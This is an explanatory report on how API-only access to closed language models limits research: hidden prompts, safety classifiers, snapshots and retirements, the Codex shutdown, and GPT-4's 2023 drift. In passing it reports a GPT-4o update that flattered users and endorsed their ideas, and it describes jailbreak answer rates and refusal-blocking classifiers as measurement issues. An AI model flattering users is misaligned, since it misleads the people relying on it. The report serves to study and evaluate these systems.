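# Limits of API-only access for academic research on frontier language models

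## What an API shows a researcher and what it withholds

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training, store what it has learned. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their most capable models on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API). A customer's program sends text to the model and receives text back, and the company charges by the token. These models are called closed, whereas anyone can download, store and run the weights of an open-weight model.

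Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, are mostly closed, and few academics can reach them except through an API. This route is convenient because a laptop and a credit card are enough to start, whereas a large open-weight model can demand hardware and skills that many groups lack, as Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) concede in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*. They also cite surveys that find closed models are commonly, and often increasingly, used in research. The conclusions such research can support depend on what happens between the prompt and the answer, most of which researchers cannot see.

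### From prompt to answer

The researcher chooses the model, the prompt, usually a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the prompt), a limit on length and, for recent models, how much effort the model should spend on reasoning. The provider may add its own instructions. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) asked GPT-5 through the API for the current date, which no model can know from its training, and got the right answer. He then added a system prompt telling the model to speak French. It gave the date in French, so his instructions had not replaced the hidden ones. His test suggests that hidden text exists, but it reveals almost nothing about what else that text contains. The hidden text matters because small changes in a prompt can shift a model's answers considerably.

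A safety classifier (a program that sorts text into permitted and forbidden kinds) may stop a request before the model produces anything, and the researcher has to guess at the rule behind the decision. For Claude Fable 5 and several other Anthropic models, the researcher gets a normal response with the stop reason "refusal" and, in most cases, a policy area: cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, or general harms. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, benign work in security, biology and machine learning can also trigger a block. OpenAI acts on accounts as well as single requests. According to its *Safety checks*, it sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk, returns errors to an organisation that repeatedly reaches the high levels, and ends that organisation's access to the model if the requests continue past a deadline,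 usually seven days.

A provider can also send a flagged request to a different model from the one the researcher named. OpenAI rerouted some suspicious cybersecurity requests in its coding tool, Codex, from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, and at first only an alpha version of one client displayed a notice, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*.

The model that does receive the request computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler turns the scores into a choice. At temperature *T*, token *i* has the probability

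p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

so a low temperature concentrates the choice on the top-scoring tokens and a high one spreads it out. A second setting, top-p, restricts the draw to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to *p*. Some APIs let researchers set these values. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, accepts custom values for neither and returns no log-probabilities (the logarithms of the p_i), as OpenAI's *Changelog* notes. And even where researchers control the sampler, Michaelov and colleagues point out, they cannot get fully deterministic output from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic: the same prompt may produce a different answer tomorrow.

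Filters also act on the answer. An Anthropic classifier can interrupt the model after it has begun to write. OpenAI may hold back a response while it runs further checks, and return nothing if a check fails. For GPT-6 Astra, it adds monitoring that can stop an agent's conversation for review. The researcher receives the text, the token counts, a reason for stopping and a model name.

Those fields are only as informative as the provider makes them. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it weakened the model's answers to requests about frontier AI development without telling the user. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the disclosure was a paragraph in a 319-page system card, the safety report that accompanies a model. Within about a day, after researchers protested, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the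 safeguard visible. In an explanation that Willison reproduced, it said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so a robust one takes longer to build. Anthropic had estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but in a study of how well Fable 5 helps with AI research, it might have affected every prompt. The researchers would then have recorded the weakened answers as the model's best.

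### Levels of access

With only text output, or pure black-box access, researchers can red-team a model by writing prompts designed to elicit harmful output and counting how often they succeed. Log-probabilities also show which answers the model nearly gave, which helps a team estimate the risk of rare failures. If a model begins a harmful answer with probability 1 in 10,000, a team that draws 1,000 samples has less than a 10% chance of seeing one. A log-probability gives the figure in a single query, provided the API reports the relevant token. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both long superseded, that has supplied probabilities for tokens that researchers choose.

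A fine-tuning API lets customers train a closed model further on their own examples while the provider keeps the weights. Researchers need it to test whether a small amount of harmful training undoes a closed model's safety training. Features like this turn black-box access into grey-box access, but providers can withdraw them. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company is closing self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and to the last active customers in January 2027. GPT-6 Astra does not support fine-tuning, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page.

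White-box access includes activations, the intermediate values a network computes while producing an answer, and gradients, which measure how the output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly. Lie-detection probes are small classifiers that search activations for signs that a model represents its own statement as false. The most direct automated searches for jailbreaks (inputs that break a model's refusals) use gradients. Researchers don't have to download a model to get either one. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US facility, gives researchers free remote access to the internal states of widely used open-weight models, and a company could in principle offer the same for a closed model.

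A researcher who has the weights can delete an internal component to see whether refusals vanish, or retrain the model by any method to test whether dangerous knowledge that the developer removed comes back. Tracing a harmful behaviour to the documents that produced it requires the training data and records such as checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). Many open-weight developers withhold these too, although the Pythia and OLMo models are exceptions. Critics of current audits cite such gaps to argue that black-box access is not enough to judge a system safe.

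### Snapshots, aliases and retirement

All these methods assume that the model behind a name stays the same. A snapshot is a version that the provider commits not to change, while an alias is a name that the provider can point to a newer version at any time. A paper that reports only an alias therefore does not identify which version it studied. Aliases and snapshots can have similar-looking names. For example, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias but `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a snapshot, because Anthropic dropped dates from its model names with the 4.6 generation, as its *Model IDs and versioning* explains. In 2025, Anthropic's practice was to switch aliases within about a week of a new release, according to its *Models overview*. OpenAI updated the model behind `chat-latest` at least four times between late June and late November 2026.

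The behavior of a model snapshot can change after release. Anthropic keeps the weights constant, but the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change, and Anthropic tells customers that such an update is the most likely cause when a stable model starts to behave differently. In September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI repaired a fault in image encoding that had degraded both models. It kept the model names the same and advised customers who use image inputs to rerun their evaluations.

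Providers also set retirement dates, after which they no longer serve a model. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but may give as little as two weeks for previews. It may also give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. OpenAI set December 11, 2026 as the retirement date for the GPT-5 snapshot dated August 7, 2025. If a study began on the snapshot's first day and was published a year later, readers would have about four months to check its results on the same model.

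Researchers can check a result by repeating the computation to see whether the same inputs and system produce the same outputs, or by replicating the finding, which means running a new experiment to see whether the claim holds. Repeating a computation through an API is difficult because sampling and hardware vary, and it becomes impossible once the model is retired. Researchers can still try to replicate the finding on a successor model, but if the result differs, they cannot tell whether the first team made a mistake or the models differ. Michaelov and colleagues write that research on a retired model expires along with the model. This is true of claims about that one model, but a claim about language models in general can hold up if other teams find the same thing in models that still exist.

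### Which claims a closed model can support

Michaelov and colleagues group these difficulties into three problems. They define a closed model narrowly, as a system that turns input text into output text by a hidden procedure.

The *versioning problem* is that past outputs are evidence about a model only if the same name still refers to the same system. The standard cautionary example is GPT-4, which measurably changed during 2023. To mitigate the problem, a provider would have to let users choose an exact version, keep it available for a reasonable period and give credible assurance of both. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no provider that did all of this. Anthropic's fixed model names and OpenAI's notice periods partly meet these requirements, but outsiders still have to trust the provider's claim that a model hasn't changed.

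The *credit assignment problem* is that outsiders cannot tell whether a system's behaviour comes from its language model. A system with a built-in calculator does better at arithmetic than its language model would alone, and hidden prompts, filters and web search create the same uncertainty, though less obviously. Michaelov and colleagues see no reliable way for researchers to solve this themselves. A provider could host the bare model, as OpenAI once did with GPT-3, or let users configure everything around it.

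The *information restriction problem* is that text output alone leaves out information researchers need, such as the probabilities a model assigns to possible words. To test whether a model's writing is consistent with the physical world, a researcher might describe a camper who has forgotten her pillow and stuffs an old sweater with something, then compare the probabilities the model assigns to "leaves" and "water" as the ending. Without those probabilities, the researcher has to ask the model which ending makes sense. This tests its ability to answer questions about sentences, which favours larger and more heavily fine-tuned models and so may make closed models look better than they are.

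From this they derive a table of research goals:

| Goal of the research | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Existence proof (some system did this at least once) | Yes | Yes |
| Generating solutions that others can verify | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation of a model | Only in principle, if one mitigates the versioning problem | Yes |
| Comparison of models | Only in principle, if one mitigates versioning and credit assignment | Yes |
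| Interpretability from behaviour | Only in principle, if one mitigates all three problems | Yes |
| Mechanistic interpretability (explaining behaviour from internal workings) | No | Sometimes; may also need training data or code |

Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to use an open-weight model wherever they can and to justify any use of a closed one. They say reviewers may reject a paper that uses a closed model without justification. They answer the objection that only closed models reach the highest performance by arguing that such claims rest on unreliable comparisons. This answer is less persuasive for safety work, where the question is often what a widely used product will do, but they accept closed models for studies of possible harms and of how people interact with deployed systems. Much red-teaming also needs only one successful attack to show that the attack can work. The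 framework matters most for studies that report rates or rankings.

The table's evaluation row lists stable versions as the only requirement, but the text also describes credit assignment as a threat to evaluation. The two are consistent if a paper evaluates the whole commercial product, but not if it attributes the result to the model.

### "Model X refuses 90% of harmful requests"

Suppose a team sends 1,000 harmful requests to a closed model and counts 900 refusals, but a classifier blocked 250 of those requests before the model wrote anything. The model itself declined the other 650, or 87% of the 750 requests that reached it. That 87% can't be taken as its rate for the full set, because a classifier tends to remove the most blatant requests, which the model might have declined anyway. The rate for the full set is between 65%, if the model would have answered every blocked request, and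 90%, if it would have answered none.

Researchers need to distinguish the model's own refusals from blocks by a classifier. In Anthropic's API, both can carry the stop reason "refusal". The policy category identifies a classifier block, but it is sometimes empty. Anthropic states that Claude Mythos 5 comes without Fable 5's classifiers, so a team with access to both models could send them the same requests and compare the responses. The team would have to trust that the models are otherwise alike.

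The team must also know that X gave the answers. Anthropic offers an optional fallback, which passes a blocked request to another model. If that second model declines 200 of the 250 blocked requests, a count based on the text alone gives 850 refusals, or 85%, which combines refusals from both models. After a fallback, later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the second model for about an hour, and those responses contain no new marker of a block. They still include the name of the serving model, which researchers can log. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), records classifier blocks and the model behind each answer, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*.

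Other conditions are harder to meet. The hidden system prompt must not be causing the refusals, but the team can only vary its own prompt and see how much the refusal rate changes. It should send each request several times, since a single response may be a fluke, and finish before the provider changes anything. Working quickly is risky because a thousand harmful requests in a week look much like the abuse that OpenAI's account checks are meant to stop, so the measurement may change the access it depends on. Safeguards also must not silently weaken answers, because a weakened answer looks like compliance.

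With an open-weight model, the team could run the weights under its own system prompt, without filters, and report the model's refusal rate on that set of requests. For X, it can report only that the service rejected 900 of 1,000 requests, 250 of them at a classifier, on certain dates, under a certain model name and with fallback off.

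## The shutdown of OpenAI's Codex model in 2023

Researchers can repeat an experiment on an API-only model only while the provider still serves it. In March 2023, OpenAI gave academics who used Codex three days' notice that it would shut it down. Codex was then a family of language models that turned plain-English instructions into code, though OpenAI now uses the name for a coding tool.

OpenAI opened Codex to selected users through its API in August 2021 (OpenAI, 2021). The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023) reports that the models were based on GPT-3, learned mainly from public code on GitHub and powered GitHub Copilot, a commercial programming assistant. OpenAI limited the rate of requests but did not charge for them. Willison (2023) observed in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API* that this was partly why people used Codex for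 many purposes besides code.

### Three days' notice

On March 20, 2023, OpenAI announced that it would shut Codex down three days later. It told customers to move to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which it called more cost-effective and more capable (Analytics India Magazine, 2023). The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan objected that GPT-3.5 was worse than Codex in some settings. Anyone checking an old Codex result would have needed Codex itself, even if the replacement had been better.

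The figure of about a hundred affected papers comes from a post on AI Snake Oil, *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*. The post reports a search of the computer science section of the preprint server arXiv, which found 96 abstracts written after August 2021 that contained the word "Codex". It calls this a likely undercount because the search left out papers published elsewhere and work in progress, and it also refers to "hundreds" of papers. The search could also overcount, since an abstract can mention Codex without the paper's results depending on it, so the figure is best read as a rough estimate.

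OpenAI's spokesperson Logan Kilpatrick answered that Codex had been a free, limited beta from the start and was not one of the company's widely available models. This is a fair reply to a business that built a product on Codex, but it is less convincing as a reply to researchers, because the beta had lasted 19 months, long enough for a research literature to develop around it. When the Twitter user jkronand (2023) complained about the short notice, another user replied that academics should use open-source tools in the first place, but those tools could not replace Codex in a study of what Codex itself could do.

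OpenAI partly reversed the decision within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company hadn't realised how much people liked the model and would keep supporting it for researchers. Researchers had to apply through a form to OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, which offered Codex "for a limited period of time". Kapoor and Narayanan complained that OpenAI had not said who counted as a researcher, how many it would approve or how long the period would last. OpenAI later listed the main Codex model, `code-davinci-002`, among models due to shut down on January 4, 2024, but did not say whether researchers' access would also end that day.

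### What a retirement destroys

Suppose a paper from 2022 reported that Codex solved 120 of 200 programming problems. To check this result, a reader might reword the prompts to see whether the phrasing mattered, sample each problem ten more times to see how much was luck, or write new problems in case the model had memorised the old ones from GitHub. All of these checks, and any extension of the study, need new answers from Codex.

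Saved material allows a narrower set of checks. If the authors kept the 200 answers, anyone can run them again, find a fault in the grading and correct the score. With the prompts and scripts, another team can give the same test to a different model. But many papers do not provide all of this material. In *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025) examined 640 papers that applied language models to software engineering between 2020 and 2025. They found that 199 did not give their exact prompt templates and 88 did not document settings such as temperature.

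When OpenAI retires a model, it also shuts down customers' fine-tuned versions of that model on the same schedule. A researcher who fine-tuned one keeps her training data but loses the model, and she will not be able to train a replacement through OpenAI because the company is closing its fine-tuning service.

### Attempts to reproduce the studies

For *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) collected 85 papers from two leading software engineering conferences of 2024. Sixty-nine of the papers used OpenAI's models. Eighteen of the 69 seemed to come with complete code and data, but only five of those were complete enough to run.

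The team ran all or part of each of the five experiments up to 30 times, or until the cost reached about $500. They estimated a 95% interval from the spread of the results and checked whether the published figure fell inside it. They partly reproduced two of the five studies and failed to reproduce the other three.

| Task in the original study | What the reruns gave | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Translating code into other programming languages | From Python, 45.6–55.3% correct (published: 79.9%); from Go, 50.1–54.5% (published: 85.5%) | Not reproduced |
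| Summarising code | No published value inside the interval | Not reproduced |
| Writing text-search patterns (regular expressions) | 5 of 26 published values inside the interval | Not reproduced |
| Finding security flaws in code | About two-thirds of published values inside the interval | Partly reproduced |
| Parsing software logs | 25 of 32 published values inside the interval | Partly reproduced |

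The summarising study, by Ahmed and colleagues, tested whether adding extra information about a piece of code to the prompt improved the model's summary. Most of the experiments, including those that measured what each addition contributed, ran on the Codex model `code-davinci-002`, so nobody can repeat them. Angermeir and colleagues could rerun only a smaller comparison on GPT-3.5 Turbo. In that rerun, the full method still slightly beat the simpler one for Java but did worse for Python and PHP.

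The largest gap was in the translation study by Pan and colleagues, and its cause is unclear. The paper named GPT-4 without a version, so the reproducing team picked the June 2023 snapshot, and it also had to rebuild the software that runs the translated programs. The typical rerun fell about 28 points short of the published figure for Python and 34 points for Go, which could come from the model, the rebuilt software or a mistake in the original. The successful reproductions are uncertain too. In the study of security flaws by Zhou and colleagues, precision (the share of reported flaws that were real) ranged from 50% to 82% across 30 runs of the same setup, an interval that includes the published 75.2% but would also include many other figures.

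Missing code and data caused more failures than retired models did. Of the 85 papers, 35 came with no code or data, and another 15 had gaps that the team could not repair. Among the 18 more promising papers, six lacked files, six had problems with software library versions, and five had faulty code. Five relied on retired models according to the team's list, or "at least four" according to their text. Some papers had several of these problems. However, retirement was the only obstacle specific to commercial language models, and outsiders had no way around it, since they could install an old software library but not an old GPT model.

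The reproduction used `gpt-4-0613` and `gpt-3.5-turbo-0125` in place of unspecified or missing versions, and OpenAI has since scheduled both of these models to shut down as well, on October 23, 2026.

Siddiq and colleagues looked for warning signs in papers and their materials but did not rerun experiments. They recorded "access and legal" problems in 28.7% of papers from 2023, 49.6% from 2024 and 40.2% from 2025, and they attribute the increase to closed APIs. The numbers only weakly support that explanation, because the category covers missing or unclear licences as well as proprietary models. A missing licence creates a legal risk for anyone who reuses the code, but it doesn't stop the code from running. Part of the increase may also come from a change in the sample, since the papers from 2024 and 2025 come mostly from three top conferences and the earlier ones from a wider mix of journals,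 conferences and preprints.

### Retirement policies since Codex

At the time of the Codex shutdown, OpenAI promised to keep its newer snapshots for only three months, according to AI Snake Oil. It kept some far longer, including the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4, which ran until March 26, 2026. From January 2024, however, only customers who had already used that snapshot could call it, so new teams could not use it to check someone else's result.

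OpenAI now usually gives three or six months' notice before it shuts down a model, a large improvement on the three days it gave for Codex. On April 22, 2026, the company listed 15 sets of models for retirement, and it shut them down on July 23. They included several coding variants of GPT-5, two "deep research" models, and a small voice model whose version date was less than ten months old, a period that a doctoral project can easily exceed.

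OpenAI has also given less notice than its policy seems to require. On October 14, 2026, it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would leave the API on January 14, 2027. Both appear to be generally available models, for which OpenAI promises at least six months' notice. It allows itself a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but it did not cite either in the announcement.

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists, so that it could make retired models available again. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for ongoing and comparative studies, and says the company hopes to reopen past models at some point. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised the promise as a first step and asked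 for practical ways to use the old models. Preserving the weights makes it possible to check results in the future, but doesn't help researchers who need to query a retired model now.

Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) says customers can ask for API access to certain retired models "in special cases", at standard prices. The page doesn't list the models or the criteria. Researchers fill in a form and the company decides, as with Codex in 2023.

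### Could providers keep old models available?

Anthropic's main argument for retiring models is cost. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* quotes its claim that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. This is because a model has to occupy expensive chips to answer immediately, whether it gets ten requests a day or ten million. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new releases.

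This is a good argument against keeping every model publicly available forever. It is weaker against a research archive, which could load an old model for one week every few months and run all the waiting experiments together. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* debated a similar proposal for Anthropic to restart old models from time to time. One expected this to cost nearly as much as running them continuously. Another replied that most of the expense comes from serving millions of users, so a monthly run would need very little computing power, though keeping the old software working might add to the cost. Neither gave figures, which only the providers have.

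The providers' exceptions suggest that they can afford to keep old models available in at least some cases. Anthropic serves some retired models at standard prices, and OpenAI tells customers that its sales team may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown. OpenAI also brought GPT-4o back to ChatGPT in 2025 after paying users objected to losing it, then retired it there in February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Like the Codex reversal, this was a temporary extension after complaints. In *The benefits of open-source AI*, Blankvoort (2026) notes that researchers also lose closed models they used as graders, and argues that keeping old models available runs against their makers' business interests. That seems to describe the obstacle better than technical impossibility does.

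Safety is a less persuasive reason for most of these retirements. An old model may have weaker protections against misuse, but OpenAI's stated reasons for its large retirements in 2025 and 2026 were declining use, reliability and easier model choice. Anthropic lists safety risks among the downsides of retiring models. A model as old as Codex also poses little danger, since anyone can now download stronger open-weight models.

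Escrow would go further than a company archive by having an outside body, such as a public computing centre, hold the weights and run approved experiments. That would protect research if a provider closed or changed its mind, whereas Anthropic's promise lasts only as long as the company does. The host would have to guard valuable weights against theft. It would also need the original serving software, hidden instructions and filters, because the weights alone would not reproduce the service that a paper had tested. Providers have an obvious commercial reason to refuse this for recent models. The risk is lower for models they have already withdrawn from sale, though old weights may still reveal methods used in new ones.

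Researchers can protect part of their work against the shutdown of a closed model by also testing an open one. Siddiq and colleagues recommend that conferences require studies of closed models to include at least one open model and to archive prompts, settings and sample outputs. Angermeir and colleagues found that half of the 85 papers they examined made no comparison with an open model. Such a comparison does not let later teams recheck a finding about Codex itself, but it gives them at least one result they can rerun.

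## Changes in GPT-4 between March and June 2023

A provider can replace the model behind a name that researchers are still using. OpenAI did this with GPT-4, then its most capable model, which it had released in March 2023. On June 13, it announced that programs calling `gpt-4` would move to a newer version on June 27. Customers who wanted to stay on the March version had to request `gpt-4-0314` instead. *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) called the undated names "stable model names", although the models behind them were about to change.

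*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, July 2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and the cheaper GPT-3.5. The first version of the paper covered four tasks: identifying prime numbers, answering sensitive questions, writing code and solving visual puzzles. A revised version covered eight tasks and changed the prime-number test.

| Task | March | June |
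|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? (first edition, 500 primes) | 97.6% correct | 2.4% correct |
| Is this number prime? (revised edition, 500 primes and 500 composites) | 84.0% correct | 51.1% correct |
| Counting "happy numbers" in a range | 83.6% correct | 35.2% correct |
| 100 sensitive questions | 21% answered | 5% answered |
| The same questions inside a jailbreak | 78% answered | 31% answered |
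| 1,506 opinion-survey questions | 97.6% answered | 22.1% answered |
| 50 easy programming problems | 52% ran and passed as delivered | 10% |
| Multi-step questions, using a Wikipedia search tool | 1.2% correct | 37.8% correct |
| US medical licensing exam | 86.6% correct | 82.4% correct |
| 467 visual puzzles | about 25% correct | 27.4% correct |

GPT-3.5 often changed in the opposite direction. Its accuracy on the 500 primes rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Individual answers could also change more than the overall score. GPT-4's exam score fell by about four points, but 12.2% of its answers were different, so the June snapshot had corrected some old mistakes while making new ones.

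The prime number results got most of the attention. Confino (2023) reported in Fortune that ChatGPT had gone from solving a simple maths problem 98% of the time to solving it 2% of the time. Many users already suspected OpenAI of degrading GPT-4 to save money, which the company denied, and they took the paper as confirmation.

### The prime-number dispute

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out that every number in the first test was prime. A program that always answered "prime" would therefore have scored 100%, and one that always answered "composite" 0%, though neither can tell primes from composites. They tested all four snapshots on 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always "composite". GPT-3.5 switched in the opposite direction. They concluded that all four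 were equally bad at the task and that OpenAI's update had mostly changed GPT-4's default answer.

The revised version added 500 composite numbers, so we can roughly estimate what GPT-4 got right. The March row below assumes it did as well on the primes as in the first version.

| | Primes correct (of 500) | Composites correct (of 500) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 488 | 352 | 84.0% |
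| GPT-4, June | 12 | 499 | 51.1% |
| Always "prime" | 500 | 0 | 50% |
| Always "composite" | 0 | 500 | 50% |

Narayanan and Kapoor's description fits the June snapshot almost perfectly but doesn't quite fit the March snapshot. The March snapshot recognised about 70% of the composites and nearly all the primes, which a model that always gave the same answer could not do.

The results probably disagree because Narayanan and Kapoor used harder composites. They excluded every number with a factor below 30 to rule out shortcuts such as checking the last digit, which left only about one in twenty of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000. The revised edition kept easier numbers, such as 4,323, which is divisible by 3. (The March GPT-4 still called it prime, after writing that 4,323 divided by 3 is 1,441 "with a remainder".) So the March model could probably spot many small factors but could not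 carry out the full test. It often listed the divisors it needed to try and then gave a result without trying them. With balanced data, the fall in accuracy shrinks from 95 points to 33, which is still a large change for anyone who was using the same prompt.

### Changed behaviour or lost ability?

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities from its behaviour. A model acquires its capabilities mainly in its long and expensive initial training, but cheaper fine-tuning can later change its behaviour considerably. A model may still be able to do something that it no longer does in response to a particular prompt.

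Much of the evidence in the revised edition supports this reading. The prime-number prompt told the model to think step by step, which usually improves answers to reasoning problems. GPT-4's replies averaged 821 characters in March and about four in June, the length of a bare "[No]".

The happy-number task shows how much the missing steps mattered. A number is happy if repeatedly adding up the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 19 leads to 82, 68, 100 and then 1. Without the instruction to think step by step, GPT-4 scored 27.0% in March and 32.0% in June, so its unaided performance had not fallen. The instruction raised its score by 56.6 points in March, to 83.6%, but by only 3.2 points in June, to 35.2%.

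The drop in programming scores was an artefact of formatting. The June snapshot enclosed its code in marks that chat programs use for display, and the website that graded the answers rejected code with these marks. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version solved 70% of the problems, while the March version still solved 52%. The huge gain on multi-step questions had a similar cause, at least in part. The search tool required answers in a fixed format, which the March version often failed to follow. In one case, the tool returned an error even though the model had found the right answer.

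Chen and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions. For example, its success rate at extracting an answer and putting it in square brackets fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. Here too the scoring was strict, since the June version used the brackets but consistently capitalised the first letter.

This does not prove that the June snapshot had kept all its abilities. Proof would require a prompt that made it write out its steps and score as well as before. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, ran an experiment of this kind on four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5. The models declined to infer a cause from a correlation in at least 92% of trials when it was presented as an academic question, but in at most 18% when they were asked for business advice on the same data. A short follow-up prompt to reconsider the causal relationships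 raised the rate to between 71% and 100%, so the models could still exercise this caution.

The distinction does little to help a researcher whose published number no longer holds. With the same jailbreak, GPT-4 directly answered 78 of 100 sensitive questions in March and 31 in June, so two teams working three months apart could have reached very different conclusions about its safety. Chen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added a stronger safety layer, but from the outside they could not tell whether the weights, a filter or both had changed.

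### What can change behind a model name

OpenAI had disclosed the change that the study measured. The two snapshots had different names, and OpenAI had announced the switch two weeks ahead. But anyone who kept using the alias `gpt-4` and missed the announcement would have been switched without knowing it. OpenAI responded on July 20, two days after the paper appeared. It acknowledged that a new version may get worse at some tasks, said it would not change a dated snapshot in ways that affect its outputs, and extended the life of the March snapshots from September 2023 to at least June 2024.

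Naming the snapshot solves the problem of a moved alias, but chat apps generally don't offer snapshots. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users and endorse their ideas to a degree many found absurd. OpenAI started to withdraw the update on April 28 and published a first explanation the next day. In a longer account on May 2, it said that its new training signals, including one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The app showed the name GPT-4o throughout, so a study of flattery in ChatGPT that collected data that week would have mixed at least two versions of the model under the same name.

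A provider can also alter the serving setup while the weights stay the same. On September 17, 2025, Anthropic published an account of three faults that had degraded Claude's answers in August and early September. Starting on August 5, one fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, but after an unrelated change to how Anthropic distributed traffic, it affected 16% in the worst hour of August 31. Another put stray Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third sometimes made the sampler drop the most probable token.

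Anthropic said that it never lowers quality because of demand, and that its own tests had not detected the problems users were complaining about. A researcher would have been even less likely to detect them. At a rate of 0.8%, about eight of every 1,000 requests would have gone to the wrong servers, though these would not have been evenly spread, because follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first. The image fault that OpenAI repaired in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September 2026 is a similar case.

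*Altered safeguards and hidden instructions* can have the same effect. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. The covert restriction that Anthropic built into Claude Fable 5 would have been hard to detect from the answers alone.

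The remaining source is *random variation*, which affects results even when the provider changes nothing. Chen and colleagues measured it for the opinion survey by running each GPT-3.5 snapshot twice. The two runs gave different answers to 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between versions, 27% of the answers differed, so chance could account for only a small part of the change.

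### Why temperature zero does not give identical answers

At temperature zero the sampler always takes the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time. It often doesn't, because the scores vary slightly between requests.

This comes from rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the sum. If a program adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10^20 from 10^20 first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A language model performs billions of additions for every token.

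The order in which the software adds numbers depends on other customers' requests. Providers process many requests together in a batch to use their chips efficiently, and the batch size affects how the software splits up the sums. The same prompt may therefore produce slightly different token scores at a busy hour than at night. The top token usually stays the same, but if two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can reverse their order. The rest of the answer may then change too, because the model builds each later token on the earlier ones.

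Chauvin and colleagues credit Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab with demonstrating this effect in 2025. Horace He proposed software whose results do not depend on the batch size, but only the company that runs the servers can install it. Providers also send successive requests to different chips, which adds variation. When Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks in August 2025, the returned log-probabilities fluctuated around stable averages.

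### Detecting a change from outside

Because of this variation, a researcher who wants to detect an update has to compare sets of answers from different times, rather than single answers, and test whether they differ by more than chance would produce. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for this that needs only text output.

The auditor sends the same prompts to a reference model and to the API and collects several answers to each. For any two answers to the same prompt, she counts the positions at which they have the same token. She then calculates

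D = A_RR + A_TT − 2·A_RT

where A_RR is the average number of matches between two reference answers, A_TT the average between two answers from the API under test, and A_RT the average between one of each. If both sets come from the same model, an answer should match the other set about as well as its own, and D should be close to zero.

Suppose a team asks a model the same yes-or-no question ten times in March and ten times in June. It answers "yes" nine times in March and three times in June, and "no" the rest of the time. The share of pairs of answers that match is 0.80 within March (A_RR), 0.53 within June (A_TT) and 0.34 between the two months (A_RT), which makes D about 0.65. To test whether this is unusual, the team repeatedly splits the 20 answers at random into two groups of ten and recalculates D. Only about 2% of these splits give a value at least this large, so a real change is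 the better explanation. If the model had answered "yes" eight times in March instead of nine, the figure would be about 7%, above the usual threshold of 5%, so samples this small can miss even fairly large changes.

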